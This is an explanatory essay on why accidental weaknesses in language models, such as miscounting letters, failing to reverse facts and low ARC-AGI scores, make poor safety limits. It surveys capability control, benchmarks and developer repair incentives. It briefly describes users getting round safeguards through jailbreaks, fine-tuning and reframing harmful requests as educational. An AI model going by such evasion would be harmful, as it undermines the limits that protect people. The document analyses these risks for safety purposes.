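# Why accidental gaps in AI capabilities make poor safety limits

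## What is an incidental gap, and what must a safety limit withstand?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its abilities are uneven by human standards. A model may solve graduate-level physics problems and then miscount the letters in a common word. Researchers call this jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe it as strong ability in some domains beside deficits in others, both measured against how people do on the same tasks.

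AI models are bad at some tasks that few people would want them to do well, such as guiding a stranger through making a weapon. One argument in AI safety is that it is a mistake to treat such a weakness as protection when it is accidental, because accidental weaknesses tend to go away. To assess this argument, we need to know how these weaknesses arise, starting with how developers build the models.

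### How developers build a language model

The raw material is an immense quantity of text from across the internet. Computers work on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one a number. The usual method is byte-pair encoding, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains in lay terms as building a vocabulary from the chunks that appear most often. Developers have different vocabularies, so the same word may be one token for one model and three for another.

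Pretraining comes next and is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token over billions or trillions of examples, and when its predictions are wrong, a training algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer chooses the text, the tokenizer and the prediction task, but nobody programs the resulting skills by hand. The developer then tests the model to find out which skills those choices happened to produce.

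Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as radiological images or good answers to customers' questions. Developers use it, along with methods that reward some outputs and penalise others, to turn a raw predictor into an assistant. They then combine the model with other software, such as web search or a filter that blocks harmful requests.

Developers release models in one of two ways. They can keep a model closed, which means the weights stay on machines they control and customers send in requests over the internet. Or they can release an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain. A developer can monitor, filter and update a closed model for as long as it runs the service, but it can't do this with a copy that someone else has downloaded.

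### Gaps by accident and gaps by design

An incidental gap is a task a model does badly because of how its developers happened to build or train it, not because anyone intended it to. For example, until recently, models asked how many r's are in "strawberry" would confidently give the wrong answer. Developers didn't intend this weakness. It arose because models receive the word as one or a few tokens rather than as ten separate letters.

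An engineered removal is a deliberate step, taken during or after training, to leave a model without a chosen capability. One of several methods is data filtering. For example, a developer might delete private telephone numbers from the pretraining text so that the model cannot recite them later. Filtering out documents about dangerous viruses is a safety measure.

An incidental gap and an engineered removal can look identical from the outside, since both lead to poor answers. But with an engineered removal, somebody chose what to take out and can say what it was, which isn't true of an incidental gap.

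Three causes of incidental gaps are common. Tokenization groups letters into chunks, so the model's input does not show the individual letters needed to answer questions about spelling. Models also do worse on subjects that their training text seldom mentions. In one study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. Finally, models can learn a fact in only one direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models which learn "A is B" do not thereby learn "B is A".

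These explanations are simpler than the evidence warrants. On *CharBench* (2025), a set of character-level tasks where models averaged 50.3%, counting performance depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on any property of the tokens. Yet tokenization is the common conjecture for why models miscount letters.

The word "gap" can also mislead, because a model may store a fact that it fails to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish failures of storage from failures of recall. They took a model to have stored a fact in its weights if it could supply the fact when given the passage leading up to it. They then asked about the same fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95–98% of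 the facts by this measure, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer immediately. When allowed to reason first, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they stored but could not recall directly.

Wikipedia is a favourable case because it is full of relatively prominent facts, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to other material. Even so, a wrong answer seems to be weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. An incidental gap is a fact about how a model performs under certain conditions, which a user may be able to change.

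### Controlling capabilities and aligning preferences

Developers mostly treat the removal of dangerous abilities as one part of alignment, the work of making a model follow human intentions and values. In *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue that the two should be separate because alignment depends on context. A request that is fine in a classroom may be criminal elsewhere, and people exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control, as they define it, sets hard limits that hold in every context. It would rule out detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, whoever asked and for whatever reason.

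Siddiqui and colleagues sort the available controls into three layers, in the order a model is built. At the data layer, the developer decides what the model trains on. Removing a capability this way requires finding nearly every document that gives rise to it, and much of the relevant material is dual-use, since the virology an attacker needs also underlies vaccines. At the learning layer, the developer changes the weights, for example by training the model to refuse or by unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge the model already has. Further training can undo much of this. The system layer consists of filters, monitors and permissions around the finished model. These can give firm guarantees in some cases, such as barring a model from a bank account whatever text it outputs, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them. Because each layer fails in its own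 way, they recommend using all three together.

Their term "capability control" covers both suppression, which hides a capability, and removal, which erases it. They count refusal training and filters as suppression, so a filter is a form of capability control even though the model behind it keeps all its capabilities. Only removal in the strict sense deliberately does what an incidental gap seems to do by luck, which is leave the model unable to perform the task.

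Incidental gaps fall outside the scheme because capability control is a set of interventions, and nobody intervened to create these gaps. When a subject is rare on the web, the resulting gap may look like the product of an intervention at the data layer, but no one searched for the documents or checked what was left. Siddiqui and colleagues' standard for deliberate controls is that nobody should be able to elicit the capability, in ordinary use or under attack. The same standard can be applied to incidental gaps.

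### Four tests for a safety limit

A safety limit is a property of a model that people rely on to prevent a harm. Developers sometimes rely on one explicitly in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In it, they may argue from inability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that the system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". That is a demanding claim, and four tests help spell out what it requires.

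A safety limit should still hold in the next version of the developer's model. Developers keep training models after release, partly to fix what users complain about. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act ("GPAI" is general-purpose AI). Companies that sign it therefore commit to a safety margin that allows for capability improvements after the assessment. This is easier to promise than to do, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 25% for its account of how it allows for later enhancements.

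A safety limit should withstand a determined user, someone with a motive and some resources who will reword the request, attach tools, pay for more computing time or, with the weights in hand, retrain the model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, collect cases of this in *Position: Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains*. With a new technique for using more computation on each answer, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, performed on a par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Big Sleep, a system that gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw that defenders do not yet know about. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers focus less on the most a model can do and more on what a person with given resources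 could get out of it in a given time. Signatories of the EU code similarly commit to safety measures that are robust enough against jailbreaking (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) and fine-tuning attacks.

Growth in model size needs a separate test from deliberate repair because either can happen without the other, and a bigger model may lose a weakness that nobody set out to fix. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the same EU code, lists training compute among the suggested triggers for testing a model again, along with inference compute (the computation a model uses while answering) and user access.

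Someone must also be able to check that the limit holds, preferably someone outside the company. Under the code, signatories generally give independent evaluators access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safety measures. Certifying that a capability is absent is harder than providing access. Siddiqui and colleagues regard it as an open challenge, because a capability that fails to appear may still exist. Accidental gaps are especially hard to certify because their edges are irregular. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats competence as a landscape of pockets and holes in which a small change of phrasing or formatting can flip the result, so failure on one question does not reliably predict failure on a similar one.

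Researchers also don't usually know why a model has a particular gap. In a large system, they can seldom tell which intermediate quantities a task requires, let alone whether the model computes them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) avoided this problem by using a task built from two known layers, but even then, uneven command of the lower layer explained only part of the failures in the upper one.

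A limit can pass each of these tests to a greater or lesser degree. A bicycle lock can be worth buying even if a thief with an angle grinder could cut it, and how much a safety limit must withstand depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. The tests apply equally to capabilities that developers remove deliberately.

### The argument in premises

The argument against relying on incidental gaps can now be set out in full.

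1. People should count on a property as a safety limit only if it survives the developer's next version, a determined user and growth in model size, and only if someone can check that it holds. (Normative.)
2. Developers repair incidental gaps once they notice them. (Empirical.)
3. Determined users get around incidental gaps that developers have left alone. (Empirical.)
4. Larger models lose many of the incidental gaps that smaller ones had. (Empirical.)
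5. Nobody can reliably check that an incidental gap holds. (Empirical, though part of the reason is conceptual: nobody specified where the gap begins and ends.)
6. Therefore, people should not count on incidental gaps as safety limits.

A gap that fails any one test is disqualified as a safety limit, so the empirical premises need not all be true of the same gap. Even if no developer ever repairs a weakness, a user may still get around it with a search engine. The argument is therefore hard to refute with a counterexample to one premise. But the empirical premises only describe what tends to happen, so a particular gap could still pass every test.

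The premise about repairs is the one most likely to fail for dangerous capabilities. Customers complain when a chatbot cannot spell, but few legitimate customers complain that it is bad at culturing pathogens, so developers have less commercial reason to repair the gaps that matter most for safety. If such a gap closes, it will more often be because users find workarounds or the model improves at related, legitimate tasks than because developers repair it deliberately.

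Some critics think engineered removal is futile because knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to cut out cleanly. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that making a capability harder to elicit is worthwhile even when removal is imperfect, since most realistic adversaries have limited resources. A defender of incidental gaps can turn this reply against the normative premise by arguing that if difficulty is what matters, difficulty that arose by luck matters too. That seems right, but the defender still needs some idea of how hard the capability is to elicit and when it will become easier. When the gap is accidental, nobody has set that difficulty or taken responsibility for measuring it.

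### Closing, closing suddenly, and never having helped

The claims that gaps close without warning and that they never protected anyone are stronger than the claim that gaps close, and each needs its own evidence.

Morris and colleagues give a small example of a gap closing. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual reasoning on which people average 64.2%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, about one standard deviation below the human mean. The next generation, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%, about half a standard deviation above it. Morris and colleagues chose the benchmark to illustrate a way of measuring jaggedness, so this is only one case, but it shows that a conspicuous weakness can disappear within one model generation.

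Researchers disagree about whether gaps close without warning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found evidence of rapid surges, in which models go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) contrasts this with a study of thousands of real-world tasks, in which MIT researchers found that ability mostly rises smoothly and sudden surges are the exception. Morris and colleagues recount a similar, older dispute. Some researchers described abilities in large models that nobody could have extrapolated from smaller ones, and others answered that the apparent jumps came from how the tests were scored. If ability does mostly rise smoothly, anyone who tracks a gap will usually see it narrowing. But this only helps people who are measuring, and ability can still jump on the one task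 that matters even when the trend across thousands of tasks is smooth.

The claim that gaps never protected anyone is about the past, and it doesn't follow from either of the other two claims. A levee that fails in its tenth year may have kept the fields dry for nine. To show that a gap prevented a harm, one would need evidence that someone sought the model's help, that the model was too weak to provide it, and that they could not easily get it elsewhere. To show that the gap prevented nothing, one would need evidence that no such case occurred. The argument in premises depends on neither finding, because it concerns what people should rely on from now on. It could be sound even if an incidental gap did stop something terrible for a few years.

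## What became of the failures at counting letters and reversing facts?

Two accidental gaps became famous. Models miscounted the r's in "strawberry", and they could recall facts in one direction but not the other. Neither gap matters for safety in itself, but researchers have closely studied their causes and the attempts to fix them, so both are good examples of what happens when a gap closes.

### How a tokenizer hides letters

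Byte-pair encoding starts with single characters and builds its vocabulary by merging them in rounds. In each round, it finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample of text, joins them into a new piece and adds that piece to the vocabulary. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. The letters t and h merge early because they so often appear together, and a later round may join "th" to "e". Common words end up as single tokens and rarer words as several. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry".

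For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers tuned during pretraining. The embedding of "berry" may resemble those of other fruit words, but the input doesn't list the token's letters. The model has to learn the spelling from indirect evidence, and it has to do this for each of the many tokens that can make up a word, because capitals, spaces and punctuation change how the tokenizer splits it. Rabe and colleagues count 22 different tokens in variants of "strawberry".

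Still, letter counts can be recovered from tokens. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) proves that a letter's count in a string is the sum of its counts in the string's tokens. In "strawberry", for example, "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two, which makes three. Since the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add them up. The proof does not establish whether training actually produces a model that does this.

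Rabe and colleagues tested how much the missing spelling matters by training two models of about 800 million parameters (weights) on the same text in the same order, and mixing each token's spelling into its embedding in one of them. The spelling raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%. But a model also has to use the letters once it has them, and the better model still failed almost three times in four. Neither model managed to write a single word backwards.

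### Why models miscount

Researchers disagree about how much tokens contribute to letter-counting errors. *CharBench* drew on 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters and tested seven models. On counting a given letter, the models averaged 77% and GPT-4o, the strongest, reached 89%. The paper found that errors depend more on the true count than on tokens, based on correlations with answering correctly of −0.31 for the true count and −0.05 for the number of tokens.

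Tokens mattered more when the question was about a letter's position, such as where the first e is in "cheese". The models averaged 44% accuracy at finding a letter's first occurrence and 32% at finding its last, and accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer.

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, make a stronger case that tokenization causes the counting failures. They asked eight open-weight models of 2 to 32 billion parameters how many characters a string contains. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were right on 97.7% of English words that formed a single token, but on only 46.2% of those that took six or more. Words that take more tokens also tend to be longer, however, so length may explain some of the drop. They also made a better comparison, between English words and random strings of the same length. Tokenizers cut random strings into smaller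 pieces, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English. If unfamiliar strings were the problem, the random ones should have been harder. Across all tasks, only 25 of the 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and random strings were easier in 23 of those.

Both results can be right. A model can learn that "berry" has two r's as a fact about that token, much as it learns that a berry is a fruit. To find a string's length or its fifth letter, it needs the letters in order, which are harder to recover from a long token.

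Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked inside models for the cause of letter-counting errors. They tested open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the right answers split evenly among 1, 2 and 3. Each model had to give the count as its next token, in a single forward pass (one run of the input through the model's layers). The models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly gave one fixed answer, typically "1", regardless of the word, and the Llama models spread their answers about evenly.

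Datta and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal numbers. At the last token of the word, the probes recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model went on to answer wrongly. They did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model has to pick its answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the components of the final layer widened the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the correct one by about 17 percentage points. Datta and colleagues call this suppression, and they found the same pattern in the larger models and in those fine-tuned to follow instructions. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model would have used it without suppression in the last layers. Models with 9 billion parameters are also small compared with leading models.

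These scores look much worse than those on CharBench, where Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, got 72% of letter counts right. The mix of correct answers in each test may explain much of the difference. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that nearly always answers "1" will do well unless the test balances the correct answers, as Datta and colleagues' test did. The same habit would make errors more common as the true count rises, which is what CharBench found.

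### What closed the counting gap

By November 2025, according to Rabe and colleagues, the most advanced models answered the strawberry question correctly when asked it directly, but small changes could still make them fail. Gemini failed when the question misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and included a distracting parenthesis, and Rabe and colleagues found other failures in ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 after only a few attempts. They also present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself, which would explain why the models improved on it before they improved on its variants.

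Models may still miscount the r's in "strawberry". Dataconomy (2025) reported in December that GPT-5.2 still counted two. A news item and a handful of screenshots are weak evidence either way, and claims about particular models can go out of date within a year. The two reports need not conflict, since the same model can answer differently depending on the wording and on whether it reasons first.

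Step-by-step reasoning is a more general remedy than training on one question. According to Boman, every token a model generates joins the text it processes for the next one. If the model first writes s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y with separators, each letter can become its own token. The model can then process the letters directly and keep a running tally instead of producing the total in one pass. In tests by Larni and colleagues, accuracy on the length of words of six or more tokens was 75% with reasoning and 46% without it, although the two groups of models were not exactly the same.

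Reasoning does not help with every task. Given four worked examples, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it. No model that Larni and colleagues tested could reliably extract the characters between two given positions in a text of a few hundred words, and the best scored 6.75%. This is the same kind of task as finding a letter in a word, only longer, so these mid-sized models still had the weakness with positions.

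The most dependable fix for letter counting is to have the model write and run code, which works even if the model's own counting doesn't improve. A one-line program returns the exact number of r's in any string, so the model only needs to recognise that the question calls for one.

### Why learning "A is B" need not teach "B is A"

The failure to reverse facts has a different cause. When a model trains on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", it predicts each token from those before it. Training therefore raises the probability of the title given the name, P(B | A). The question "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" depends on the probability of the name given the title, P(A | B). In probability theory, Bayes' rule connects the two:

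P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

But the training procedure doesn't force a model's weights to follow this rule for each fact. A person who learns the sentence can recall the fact in either direction, whereas the model is trained on only one of the two predictions.

Berglund and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with invented people, so that the facts could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data. They wrote 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, paraphrased each one 30 times without changing its order, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. When a question followed the order of the training text, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. In the opposite order, accuracy was 0.1% and 0.0%. Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. They also tried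 other model sizes, another model family, a question-and-answer format and extra training facts stated in both orders, but none of these helped.

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When they then asked for the child of each parent in the pairs it had supplied, it answered correctly only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This result is less certain than the one with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. The older Llama models, which had no such training, showed the same asymmetry.

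From the start, the reversal failure affected only facts that the model had to retrieve from its weights. When the prompt included the fact "A is B", GPT-4 easily inferred "B is A".

### Repairs and explanations

If models fail to reverse facts because they are trained on text in only one direction, an obvious remedy is to train them in both. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text once as written and once backwards. Reversing the word order also scrambles names, so that "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". They therefore tried versions that kept names intact, or that cut the text into random chunks and reversed only the order of the chunks.

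On an artificial task with made-up names, ordinary training scored 0% on reversed facts, while reverse training that kept names intact scored 100%. Reversing word by word worked for two-word names (95.8%) but failed for five-word names (2.0%). On synthetic biographies, reverse training raised the models' accuracy at naming a person from 0% to 99% when they were given all the details in the biography, but accuracy stayed at zero when they were given only a date of birth. On real celebrities, a model with 1.4 billion parameters named the child of a given parent 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model trained the ordinary way with the same amount of computation. Reverse training clearly works on the mechanism behind the reversal failure, but it gave this small model little usable knowledge.

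A lighter change to the data can also help. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the recipe for the fine-tuning data and raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%. This counts against the view that models that predict text from left to right can never learn to reverse facts.

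Other researchers changed the training objective. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary next-token training with masked training, in which the developer hides words anywhere in a sentence and the model fills them in using the text on both sides. On the fictional celebrities devised by Berglund and colleagues, ordinary training again scored close to 0%. BERT-Large, a masked model, reached 86.4%, and Gemma-3 4B, a left-to-right model fine-tuned on partly masked text, reached 45.0%. Accuracy fell back to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for, because the models learned to produce that name only if training had made them predict it.

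It is less obvious why training on "[blank] is B" should help with "B is [blank]". Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in blanks in any order, and they show the reversal curse less. In a simplified one-layer version, the support that a visible word B gives the answer A is α × Y(A,B), where Y(A,B) is the stored strength of the association from B to A, and α is how heavily the model weighs B's position when it fills the blank. Moving B to the other side of the blank changes α but not Y, so training on "[blank] is B" strengthens an association that "B is [blank]" also uses. Jeon and colleagues prove this only for one layer, but they report that two large masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, behave consistently with it.

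Ordinary training on "A is B" strengthens the association from A to B, which is a separate number, Y(B,A). This fits what Coda-Forno and colleagues found when they compared the internal states of their repaired models. The states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not tell whether a step between states led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. The repaired models seemed to have stored a second entry for each fact rather than learned that the two sentences express the same thing, though the test could have missed a more complicated link between the entries.

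Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the failure to reverse facts to how models represent the people and things in those facts. When they gave standard models a single symbol for each entity instead of a multi-token name, the models learned to reverse facts with no special training. They scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. Wang and Sun suggest that models have two problems with ordinary names. A model represents the same person differently when it reads the name and when it predicts it, so what it learns in one role does not carry over to the other. Names that share tokens also interfere with each other, so learning about one Smith disturbs what the model has stored about another. A design that predicts representations of entities instead of words learned to reverse facts, but it got worse as more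 entities shared a first or last name.

The reversal curse follows from a particular combination of training objective, data and representation, and researchers have weakened it by changing each of the three. The explanations above differ in emphasis, but none implies that the curse is a fixed limit of the technology.

### Reversal in current models

The best recent measurement comes from the Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues. When GPT-5 had to answer immediately, it recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored if the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% if the question reversed it. Reasoning raised its score by 12 points on questions in the original order and by 19 on reversed ones, which cut the difference from 9 points to 2.

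On multiple-choice questions, none of the 13 models did noticeably worse when the question was reversed, and nine did better. So the models could recognise the right answer to reversed questions, although they struggled to produce it. This suggests that one way reasoning might help is by letting a model write down a few candidates and then check each one in the direction it learned the fact. Calderon and colleagues conclude, more generally, that reasoning helps a model retrieve what it has stored.

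GPT-5's 74% and GPT-3's 0% don't show that the reversal curse is gone, because the tests differed. Berglund and colleagues made sure that their models saw each test fact in only one order. A fact from Wikipedia may appear on many other pages, in both orders, and a model that has read both can answer without being able to reverse facts. Golovneva and colleagues make the same point about web text in general, where common facts appear in both orders but rare ones may appear only once. Ordinary training still fails almost completely when researchers recreate the original conditions with newer models, as Coda-Forno and colleagues did with Gemma-3.

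Jeon and colleagues note that left-to-right prediction also remains the dominant way to train language models, so the improvement at the frontier is probably due more to abundant text and reasoning than to any of the fixes proposed in research papers. A user who is unsure whether a model can retrieve a fact can put the relevant page in the prompt, since models have always been able to use facts given there in either direction.

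### A weak route can outlast the failure it caused

Models are weak at counting letters and reversing facts when they answer directly, in a single pass. The small models that researchers have examined still answer badly this way. Most of the failures users saw have disappeared without models needing to get better at answering directly, because they can now spell the word out, run a program, reason about candidates or read the fact in the prompt.

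This makes it easy to overestimate or underestimate a gap. GPT-5 missed about a quarter of the reversed questions about facts it had stored when tested without reasoning, but only about 7% with reasoning on. A safety assessment based on the test without reasoning would overstate the gap in the system that people use. A correct answer to the strawberry question, meanwhile, is poor evidence that a model can count letters, since the developer may have trained it on that word.

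A gap works as a safety limit only if every route to the capability is weak at once. Even a correct and detailed explanation of why a model fails covers only the route it describes. Researchers had a sound explanation of why tokens hide letters, but a model could still count the letters by writing them out one by one.

These two cases generalise only so far, because the information the model needed was easy to get. The user had typed the word, and the fact was either in the weights or easy to paste into the prompt. Workarounds help less when the knowledge is missing altogether. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered only 5–20% of the facts that models had not stored, a much smaller share than of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

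## Why do developers close the gaps that users notice?

When language models miscounted the r's in "strawberry", the mistake harmed nobody but embarrassed the companies that sell them. Some of these companies seem to have trained their models on the question, probably for commercial reasons. A failure that users notice hurts the developer's sales or reputation. Someone turns the failure into a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a score, and buyers and journalists use the score to compare models. Developers then make or buy training material for the skill, and the next model does better.

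If most gaps close this way, they should close fastest where the failure is visible, someone will pay for the skill, and the repair is cheap. Gaps that no customer cares about could stay open for years. Dangerous skills look like an exception to the premise that developers repair the gaps they notice.

### How a failure becomes training material

Much of the repair work uses reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model many attempts at a task, and a grader, usually automated, scores each one. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the successful strategies more likely. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, drawing on both the companies that build these tasks and the labs that use them. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Mathematics and coding came first, and office work such as filing expense reports is now growing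 quickly. To explain the choice of subjects, one founder said that labs care most about what is valuable and what they can quantify, which is close to what the commercial explanation predicts.

Some developers employ people to find out why a weakness persists. Anthropic's 2026 job advertisement *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* offers $500,000 to $850,000 a year for work that includes designing coding tasks and diagnosing why a model does or doesn't improve at a particular kind of software engineering.

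Practice can strengthen a weak skill, but it can't easily create one from nothing, because if every attempt fails, the training algorithm has no success to reinforce. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted models to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, before training them on a task. When a model knows too little about a subject to succeed even occasionally, the developer first needs someone who can write out good answers.

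### Paying specialists to write what the web lacks

Developers pay to close these gaps. According to The Information, one company paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions in subjects including medicine, law and physics, and OpenAI used the answers to help its models answer similar questions from customers. Each answer took about two hours, so it cost about $200. One question asked for a comparison of laboratory methods for testing thousands of disease-linked genetic variants on a budget of under $50,000. Questions like this call for practical judgement that researchers probably rarely write about online.

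*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a similar market for practice tasks. Doctors, lawyers and finance professionals design the tasks, write the expected solutions and sometimes grade the models' work. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic, which long focused on code, is buying more tasks in biology. An executive at Invisible, a firm that supplies training data, told Fast Company Middle East that a client may expect 50 experts in a field such as computational biology overnight, and usable data within a week. Anthropic's cybersecurity team has advertised for a *Research Engineer* to build training environments for secure coding and for repairing software flaws.

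Filling in a neglected subject is cheap by the standards of these companies. A thousand tasks at the top of the usual price range would cost $2 million. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training takes about $2,400 of computing per task, which would add $2.4 million. They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on practice environments in a year. It is hard to say whether a thousand tasks would be enough for a given subject, and none of these sources measures how much the purchased material improved a model. But if a model is weak at something only because the web has little about it, a developer who wants to fix that can probably afford to.

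### How fast the ARC-AGI gaps closed

The ARC Prize Foundation designs its ARC-AGI benchmarks around tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The benchmarks are a useful test of the commercial explanation because no customer needs these tasks done, so a developer gains mainly reputation from a high score. Reputation seems to have been enough to interest developers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all included ARC-AGI results in the official descriptions of their models in 2025.

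AI models went from failing almost every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle to solving almost all of them in 18 months. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and treats anything under 5% as noise. By December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Its *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November.

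ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score for each level depends on how many actions the model takes (a) compared with a human baseline (h):

level score = (h / a)², with h / a capped at 1.15

A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human baseline therefore gets 1% for the level. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which also preserves their hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on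 the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one, a figure Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The squared score exaggerates the jump somewhat, because a model that solves a level slowly earns almost no points. But the foundation also found that frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

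OpenAI's reaction to its 7.8% score shows how a published score puts pressure on a developer. The company argued that the official test discarded its model's reasoning after every move, The Decoder reported. It published its own results with two settings changed, in a post whose title said the changes had tripled its scores. Two months after the 7.8% result, OpenAI advertised the 99.9% score in its *GPT-6 Astra* launch post.

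### Targeted repair or general improvement?

These histories fit the commercial explanation, but they would look much the same if models had become better at everything. There is some evidence that training on ARC-like puzzles helped. The puzzles encode colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or the colour code, but the model's reasoning correctly referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. Chollet and colleagues infer that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, though they can't tell whether Google included it on purpose or how much it raised the score.

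Targeting is a less convincing explanation for the ARC-AGI-3 result. The foundation kept most of the games private and designed them to be unlike the public examples, so a developer would have gained less by training on the public games. The foundation regards GPT-6 Astra's result as meaningful progress towards general ability.

The difference matters for safety. If gaps close only when developers train on them, a weakness that nobody tries to fix may last. If they close because models are getting better at learning unfamiliar things, a weakness can disappear without anyone targeting it. The ARC-AGI scores don't show which is more common.

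A gap can close in the best models and stay open in cheaper ones. In October 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5% and 0.42% on the same tests. Gaps in cheaper models offer little protection if a harm needs only one capable model, since a determined user will pick the best one available.

### Quality filters and the rare material they drop

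Developers could also accidentally close gaps by changing how they clean web text. Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers usually run it through quality filters, which discard pages that look like junk, whatever their subject.

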